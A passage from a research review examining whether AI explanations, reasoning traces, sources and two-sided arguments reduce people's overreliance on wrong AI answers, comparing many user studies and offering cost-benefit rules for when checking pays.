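In the study by Palod and colleagues, traces raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. This doesn't fit their conclusion that both traces and one-sided arguments persuade people to accept answers, right or wrong, though their results for one-sided arguments do. "False trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest in the group that saw only the answer, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for traces and 43.9% for one-sided arguments. They nevertheless write that both kinds of explanation increased it.

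The paper reports no significance tests for these comparisons. Each group made only about 100 decisions about wrong answers, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance. Every difference in the table's last column is smaller than that.

The summaries are the closest these experiments come to testing simplified explanations. People who read a summary accepted fewer right answers than people who read the full trace (66% against 75%) and almost as many wrong ones (51% against 54%). A summary takes less time to read, but it leaves out steps where a reader might have found a mistake. The experiments found no sign that shortening the reasoning made errors easier to catch, though the groups were too small to rule this out.

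Palod and colleagues also asked participants how familiar each problem was, which allows a rough comparison between easy and hard questions. When people said they could not solve a problem, they judged 47% of the AI's answers correctly without an explanation, 51% with a one-sided argument, and 57% to 59% with the other kinds of explanation. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 80% correctly without an explanation and 62% to 79% with one. This looks more like the maze results, where the explanation helped on hard tasks, than the biography results, where it seemed to help on easy ones.

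But the comparison is weak. Participants rated their own familiarity, so overconfident people may account for some of the difference. Only those who said they knew an answer had to write it down before seeing the AI's. Each group also made only about 200 judgments in total, spread across three levels of familiarity.

After each judgment, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Half of all the AI's answers were right. When participants rated a reasoning trace helpful, they had accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they rated it unhelpful, they had accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. The ratings may partly reflect decisions people had already made, since someone who has just accepted an answer has a reason to say the explanation was useful. Either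 way, a high helpfulness rating is not evidence that an explanation improves decisions.

### Contradictions and missing steps

Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues prepared for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with these explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations (p = .002). They accepted about 73% of wrong answers without any explanation, averaged over replies with and without sources, so a contradictory explanation was hardly better than none at reducing overreliance.

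These contradictions occurred in three questions without the researchers planting them, and those questions may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often a contradiction would lead people to reject a right answer.

Contradictions were also the most common way that people caught ChatGPT's errors in the 2023 experiment, and 40.7% of participants' reasons for rejecting a wrong explanation involved one. For example, one claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT labeled the claim false but then confirmed both facts, which a reader can notice without any outside knowledge.

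Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors on purpose. They hired 800 people on Mechanical Turk at $12 to $15 an hour and showed each of them one picture with a short description of someone's behaviour. An AI judged whether the behaviour was acceptable and gave its reasoning step by step. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact, and had added a contradiction, added an invented detail or removed an important step in the rest. They then asked participants whether the reasoning contained an error:

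| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement with the AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Detail invented | 66.3% | 3.38 |

People noticed contradictions and invented details much more often than missing steps, probably because they could check the text against the description and picture in front of them, whereas a missing step left no text to check. Park and colleagues also examined the reasoning of six models that work with images and text, and found that missing steps, the type of error people noticed least often, were the most common.

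When the reasoning contained confident phrases such as "without doubt", the odds that a participant reported an error were about 39% lower than with neutral wording. That would reduce a detection rate of 50% to 38%. The confident wording had no measurable effect on participants' trust or their agreement with the conclusion.

These results probably overstate how often people notice errors in ordinary use, because the researchers asked them directly whether there was one. They also don't measure overreliance, because the averages in the table combine cases where the AI's judgment matched the accepted label, which were half of the total, with cases where it didn't. Contradictions lowered agreement by an average of 0.7 points across the two kinds of cases, so they may have prevented some right answers as well as some wrong ones.

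### Sources and evidence

A link to a source can let people check facts that they can't verify from the explanation alone. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to an answer without an explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. Acceptance of right answers rose from 67.2% to 73.4%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Sources also increased the average time people spent on a question when the answer was wrong, from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes.

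However, most participants (189 of 308) didn't click on any links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who ignored the links and 19.5% for people who had none. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Even so, nearly two-thirds of them accepted the wrong answer, although the researchers had found the sources to be real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants wrote that they trusted an answer more because it had sources, which would be a problem if the sources were irrelevant or invented.

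Adding an explanation to the sources again raised acceptance of wrong answers, from 68.2% to 76.9%, and of right answers, from 73.4% to 79.9%. Theta was right only half the time, so people were slightly less accurate with both than with sources alone. If the AI were right more than about 57% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, people would be more accurate with both, though they would still accept more of its wrong answers than with sources alone.

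Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made the evidence much easier to consult. Their 208 Prolific participants, who received £4.50 for about half an hour, assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small language model, along with its certainty as a percentage. They could click to open two documents on the same screen. One group saw no further explanation, another saw an explanation of the verdict, and the third saw an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research:

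| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | People who opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

Only three people never opened any evidence. Explanations made people less likely to open all of it, but had no significant effect on how often they used the AI's verdict (p = .164). People used the verdict more often when the AI's certainty was above 50% than when it was below (63% against 47%). Participants who saw an explanation of the verdict said they had based 71% of their decisions on the evidence and 61% on the explanation. (They could name more than one basis.)

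The explanations referred to particular passages in the documents. For the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build, the explanation quoted a line from the first document saying that a windmill on a good site could do so in three years or less. A participant could open the document and look for that line. Warren and colleagues think this may be why explanations did not increase overreliance, although they had in other fact-checking experiments. Some participants said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic by comparing an explanation with the evidence.

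However, every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show that this access lowered overreliance. Participants who had doubts could also ask for more research, whereas those in the other experiments had to decide whether the AI was right. This cautious option probably explains part of the low overreliance, but it also led people to set aside 27% of the right verdicts. Outside the laboratory, setting aside a right verdict would lead to extra research rather than a wrong decision.

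Evidence looked less helpful in the 2023 experiment. On the claims ChatGPT got wrong, people who read Wikipedia passages without an AI verdict were 54% accurate, only a little better than people with no help. People who saw the passages together with ChatGPT's explanation were 43% accurate, which was not significantly better than the 35% for the explanation alone (p = .15). They spent 2.7 minutes on each claim instead of 1.0, so they evidently read the passages, but the extra reading did not clearly protect them from the wrong verdict. The passages were long, and for about a fifth of the claims they lacked some of the necessary facts.

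### Arguments for both sides

Si and colleagues also showed people arguments for and against a claim side by side, without a verdict from ChatGPT, so people had to decide which argument was better. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% (p = .009) when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation would have been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% (p = .008) when it would have been right. People often judged the claim correctly when one argument was weak or when both supported the same conclusion, but a convincing argument for the wrong side misled some of them.

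Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right. If that share is *p*, two-sided arguments improve overall accuracy when their gain on the AI's errors outweighs their loss on its right answers:

21(1 − p) > 14p

This holds when *p* is below 60%. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so people did better overall with its ordinary explanation, even though they accepted more of its errors.

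Palod and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared arguments for and against an answer with an argument for it alone. With both sides, people accepted wrong answers less often by 11 percentage points and right answers less often by 6, which puts the break-even point at about 64%. Compared with the answer alone, two-sided arguments appeared to help with both right and wrong answers. Palod and colleagues write that no other kind of explanation did this, but the summaries of the trace also did, by smaller amounts. The fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 47% is about seven decisions.

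## Why difficulty has opposite effects in different experiments

A highlighted path made people accept far fewer wrong answers on the hardest mazes. In the biography task, highlighted words made no measurable difference on the hardest texts, and the only sign of a benefit was on the easy ones. Fok and Weld's theory could explain both results. They argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer.

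### Answers that are slow to find and quick to check

Fok and Weld illustrate their comparison between mazes and NP-complete problems with a colouring task. The goal is to colour every point in a network red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Finding such a colouring can require an enormous search, because the number of possible colourings triples with each added point. Checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each line. A finished colouring therefore serves as a certificate, meaning that anyone can check it to confirm that a solution exists.

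A highlighted path does the same for a maze, and the time needed to check it depends only on its length. (The comparison holds for people. Computers can solve even a large maze quickly, which isn't true of large colouring problems.)

In Fok and Weld's version of the task, the question is whether a maze has any route from the entrance to the exit. The AI can prove a yes answer by drawing an unbroken path, but it can't prove a no answer this way, because a person would have to rule out every possible route. If the AI answers yes but its path goes through a wall, the person knows only that the proof has failed, and has to solve the maze to learn the answer.

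Small changes to the question can remove the benefit of an explanation. Fok and Weld imagine a maze in which the AI names the closest of three exits and draws a path to it. They conjecture that this explanation would fail, because the person would still have to find the routes to the other two exits. They also conjecture that drawing paths to all three exits would work, because the person could compare their lengths. But the comparison helps only if the person trusts that each path is the shortest one to its exit, which the drawing doesn't prove.

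The same kind of explanation can also let people check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, a person can check the answer by reading that sentence. In Fok and Weld's contrasting example, an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. But the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible, so a person has to read the whole review to find the mistake.

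Highlighted words can still reveal an error if they show that the AI relied on something irrelevant. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom improves decisions. First, an AI often makes mistakes for reasons that look sensible, as with the film review. Second, it can be right for a bad reason. People may then reject the right answer, and even those who don't have to do the task themselves from the start, so they save no time.

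On this theory, an explanation can help people without describing how the AI reached its answer. The maze studies fit this theory, because the paths helped people even though Vasconcelos and colleagues drew them for a simulated AI. The apartment-price formula described its model exactly but didn't help people catch the model's errors.

### Fok and Weld's table of results

To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from 25 papers. They mark whether each explanation enabled verification and whether people and the AI achieved complementary performance:

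| Explanation enabled verification | Complementary performance | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 5 |
| No | Yes, but the explanation's contribution is unclear | 3 |
| No | No | 21 |

The five successes involved mazes, quiz questions, questions about Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions on which people could interact with the AI. In the three unclear cases, people also achieved complementary performance when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Two of these cases are the product reviews and law-school questions that Bansal and colleagues used.

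If verification and clear success were unrelated, the five results would line up this exactly about once in 119,000 tries, so chance is very unlikely to explain the match. Fok and Weld's coding might explain it. They don't describe how they decided whether an explanation enabled verification, and they presumably knew how each experiment had turned out. An explanation that had helped people may have looked more verifiable to them for that reason.

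Two of the studies, for example, gave people written arguments about multiple-choice questions on long texts. Fok and Weld classify the arguments that failed as unverifiable and the interactive ones that succeeded as verifiable. The difference may be real, because a follow-up question can expose a weak argument. But someone who hadn't seen the results might have classified both the same way.

The maze result also can't establish complementary performance, because Vasconcelos and colleagues compared the accuracy of people who saw the path with that of people who saw only the AI's answer.

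Fok and Weld also cite two studies in which explanations improved decisions by revealing the AI's errors, without proving any answer right. One, on classifying images, is among the three unclear cases. The other, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), is missing from the table, although it reports complementary performance.

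A fairer test would first measure verifiability with one group of people and then use it to predict how much the explanation helps another group. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure that could work for this, based on whether a language model's justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. It reports that improving justifications on this measure requires outside information suited to the subject.

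### Adding the chance of finding an error

The cost-benefit account is mainly about how much effort a check takes, while Fok and Weld's theory is about whether the check works. The earlier break-even rule can include both. As before, *b* is the bonus for a right answer, *p* is the AI's chance of being right and *c* is the cost of checking. Let *d* be the chance that checking exposes an error if there is one. If the participant corrects every error she finds and never rejects a right answer, checking pays when

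b(1 − p)d > c

Correcting an error can take further work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workers who hand tasks to an AI, adds the cost of redoing the task whenever a check finds a mistake. If redoing the task costs *w*, the rule becomes

(1 − p)d(b − w) > c

Suppose a right answer earns a participant 20 cents and, as in the earlier illustration, the AI is right 80% of the time and her time is worth a third of a cent per second. A large maze is an example of effort difficulty. Solving it takes her 30 seconds, which costs 10 cents, and would expose 90% of the AI's errors. Without an explanation, she accepts the AI's answer, because solving the maze would gain her only 20 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 3.6 cents. With a highlighted path, she can find the same errors in 4 seconds, which costs 1.3 cents. If she finds an error, she still has to spend 10 cents' worth of time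 solving the maze, so the check is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × (20 − 10) = 1.8 cents. This is more than the check costs, so she checks.

A biography that fits two professions equally well is an example of ambiguity difficulty. Reading it takes 15 seconds and costs 5 cents, while looking at the highlighted words takes 5 seconds and costs 1.7 cents. Either check reveals only 10% of the AI's errors, because she has no firm view of the answer. Checking the highlights therefore gains her 0.2 × 0.1 × (20 − 5) = 0.3 cents, which is less than it costs. She does better to accept the answer even though the highlights make checking three times as fast, and a check that took no time would still gain her only 0.3 cents. If she also rejected one right answer in 20, she would lose 0.8 cents on average, and checking would make her less accurate.

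The table adds an easy biography, which takes as long to read as the ambiguous one but leaves little doubt about the answer. It shows the net gain from checking, in cents:

| | Errors that checking exposes | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze | 90% | −6.4 | +0.5 |
| Easy biography | 90% | −1.4 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous biography | 10% | −4.6 | −1.4 |

In this respect, the easy biographies are more like the hard mazes than the easy mazes. Reading a biography takes some effort, but the answer is clear after reading an easy one, so pointing to the right words can save work without hiding the error. The smallest mazes took so little effort that people caught nearly all the errors without help.

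The rule shows how both results could be true, but the evidence that the explanation's effect changed with difficulty is weak in both experiments. Zhang and colleagues' participants also earned a bonus of only a penny per right answer, so the rule wouldn't predict that they would check at all.

More effort sometimes helps people find an error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* assumes that a quick check catches obvious mistakes, while catching the rest takes more work, such as redoing the task, consulting other sources or asking an expert. Rereading an ambiguous biography adds little, but a participant who could look the person up online might settle the question in a minute. A case that is ambiguous in an experiment can therefore be resolvable with more work outside it.

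### Checks that find nothing

The rule predicts that explanations will make little difference on ambiguous cases, but it gives no reason for them to do harm. Harm could arise if people misjudge what a check has told them. When a participant checks an answer and finds nothing wrong, the chance that it is right becomes

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

If an AI is right 80% of the time, an answer that passes a check has a 98% chance of being right when the check exposes 90% of errors, but only an 82% chance when it exposes 10%. Someone who treats the weaker check like the stronger one will be much too confident in the answer.

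Confidence also affects whether people check at all. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who can ignore, trust or verify a research finding. In the model, verifying is at least as good as trusting when the reader's confidence is no higher than 1 − *c*/*D*, where *c* is the loss from checking itself and *D* is the loss from trusting a wrong finding. If *c* is a tenth of *D*, checking is better than trusting whenever the reader is less than 90% sure. This assumes that checking exposes every error. If it exposes only half, the limit falls to 80%, and if it exposes one in ten, checking is never better than trusting.

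### Knowledge of the subject

The chance of exposing an error depends on the person as well as the task. Fok and Weld draw on research into group problem solving. Laughlin and Ellis found in 1986 that a group needed only one member who could demonstrate the right answer to a mathematical problem. The others didn't have to be able to solve the problem, but they had to know enough to recognize a correct solution.

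In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared several kinds of explanation on two tasks: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and identifying the main type of tree cover in a forest. According to Zhang and colleagues, feature-based explanations improved reliance only in the reoffending task, which participants knew more about.

Ambiguity alone doesn't easily explain this result, because nobody can be sure whether a defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld give this prediction as an example of a decision that no explanation can fully verify. But knowledge can still help people spot some bad advice, for instance if the AI ignored a long criminal record. Fok and Weld's table lists no complementary performance for either of Wang and Yin's tasks, so reliance can become more appropriate without the person and the AI together doing better than the AI alone.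 The tasks also differ in many ways besides how much people know about them, so knowledge may not be the cause.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), novices and experts judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately. Novices accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions than experts did, but they were more accurate overall because they also accepted more of its right ones. The AI alone was right about 80% of the time, and in most conditions people who had its help were right less often than that. Written reasoning made people accept more of the AI's suggestions, both right and wrong, much as in the experiments with language models.

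### How people decide to override an AI

Chen and colleagues paid 26 people $35 each to think aloud while they used an AI. Most had a lot of experience with machine learning. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half sorted biographies into the same five professions that Zhang and colleagues used. Everyone judged 16 cases alone, then again with an AI that was wrong on six of them.

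For eight of the cases, participants saw a feature-based explanation. For the other eight, they saw an example-based explanation, which showed two similar cases from the AI's training data with the AI's answer and the correct answer for each. Overall accuracy was as follows:

| | No AI | Feature-based explanation | Two similar cases | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
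| Biographies | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

Participants overrode the AI for three main reasons. Some already had a strong view of the answer, such as one who knew that truck drivers can earn a good salary. Some disagreed with the explanation, for instance because it gave a feature too much weight. Others saw signs that the AI was unreliable on that kind of case.

When a case is ambiguous, people are less likely to have strong views about the answer or what counts as evidence. Unsure participants tended to study the explanation more closely and to follow the AI if they found nothing clearly wrong. In ten instances, a participant dropped a correct classification of a biography after seeing wrong advice with a feature-based explanation. Three of these people said they were unsure, three agreed with the explanation, and four disagreed with it but followed the AI anyway. A rule based only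 on the chance of finding errors can't explain the last four, because they had already noticed a fault.

With feature-based explanations, participants were less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong than they had been alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that these explanations increased overreliance. But no group saw the AI's answer without an explanation, so the answer itself may have caused most of the drop in accuracy.

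The published counts suggest that nearly all the benefit of showing similar cases came when those cases contained a clear warning. In 23 of the 78 decisions where the AI was wrong, it had also been wrong on both of the similar cases shown. This never happened when the AI was right. Participants answered correctly in 20 of those 23 decisions. In the other 55, they were correct only 14 times (25%), hardly more often than with feature-based explanations (16 of 78, or 21%). The warning worked somewhat like the blue line in the third maze study, except that participants had to notice it themselves.

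Such a warning can help on an ambiguous case because a person can see that the AI has failed on similar cases without knowing the answer to this one. The correct answers to those similar cases may also have given participants a hint. But the study was small, and Chen and colleagues treat its statistics as exploratory. They also note that Wang and Yin found example-based explanations less effective than feature-based ones, though the two studies used different kinds of examples.

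### Reviews of many experiments

Combining many experiments could show whether the pattern extends beyond a few tasks, but reviewers have not grouped them in a way that would test this. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of earlier experiments, compares tasks by their risk, the expertise they require and how subjective the decision is. It warns that people may rely on an AI more when they find a task hard, so the results may not apply to tasks where people outperform the AI.

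In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI help outperformed people without it by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI help did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

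The gain over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = .002). The analysis didn't measure overreliance, so this doesn't mean that explanations reduced it. The gain was also larger when the AI was better than people at the task, where trusting the AI more would be enough to raise accuracy. The result comes from comparing different experiments rather than randomly assigned groups, so other differences between the experiments could also account for it. Vaccaro and colleagues compared decisions with creative tasks but did not separate effort from ambiguity. They also excluded simple classifiers and simulated AI systems, so neither the biography experiments nor the maze experiments were eligible.

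Designs that make people more doubtful without helping them find errors may just replace overreliance with underreliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which 400 people answered law-school questions or estimated quantities in images. The researchers tried a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words in the AI's output, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions but generally did not make reliance more appropriate.

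### The main experiments compared

The table below summarizes the main experiments. In most rows, the last column compares the explanation with the AI's answer alone. Bansal and colleagues instead compared it with the answer plus the AI's confidence, and Chen and colleagues compared it with people working alone. The column on visible errors is inferred from how each explanation works, not measured, so the same objection applies to it as to Fok and Weld's coding.

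| Experiment | Main difficulty | Explanation | Are errors visible in it? | Bonus per right answer | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues: large mazes | Effort | Highlighted path | Yes, quickly | None; 1 or 50 cents in Study 4 | Fell |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues: large mazes | Effort | Directions in words | Yes, but slowly | None | No clear change |
| Zhang and colleagues: easy biographies | Little ambiguity | Highlighted words | Often | £0.01 | Seemed to fall |
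| Zhang and colleagues: hard biographies | Ambiguity | Highlighted words | Seldom | £0.01 | No clear change |
| Bansal and colleagues: beer reviews | Some ambiguity | Highlighted words | Seldom | 5 cents, plus extra for high scores | Seemed to rise |
| Bansal and colleagues: book reviews | Some ambiguity | Highlighted words | Seldom | 5 cents, plus extra for high scores | Seemed to fall |
| Bansal and colleagues: law-school questions | Effort | Short arguments | Only with careful reasoning | 30 cents, plus extra for high scores | Seemed to rise |
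| Schemmer and colleagues: hotel reviews | Ambiguity | Highlighted words | Seldom | 12 cents | No clear change |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues: first apartment experiment | Ambiguity | Visible formula | Only if people notice the odd layout | None | Less correction of one large error |
| Kim and colleagues: factual questions | Lack of knowledge | Written paragraph | Sometimes, through contradictions | None | Rose slightly |
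| Palod and colleagues: science and mathematics problems | Effort and lack of knowledge | Reasoning trace | Sometimes, to people who can follow it | 25 cents | No clear change |
| Chen and colleagues: income and biographies | Ambiguity | Two similar cases | When the AI was wrong on both | None | No clear loss of accuracy on the AI's errors |
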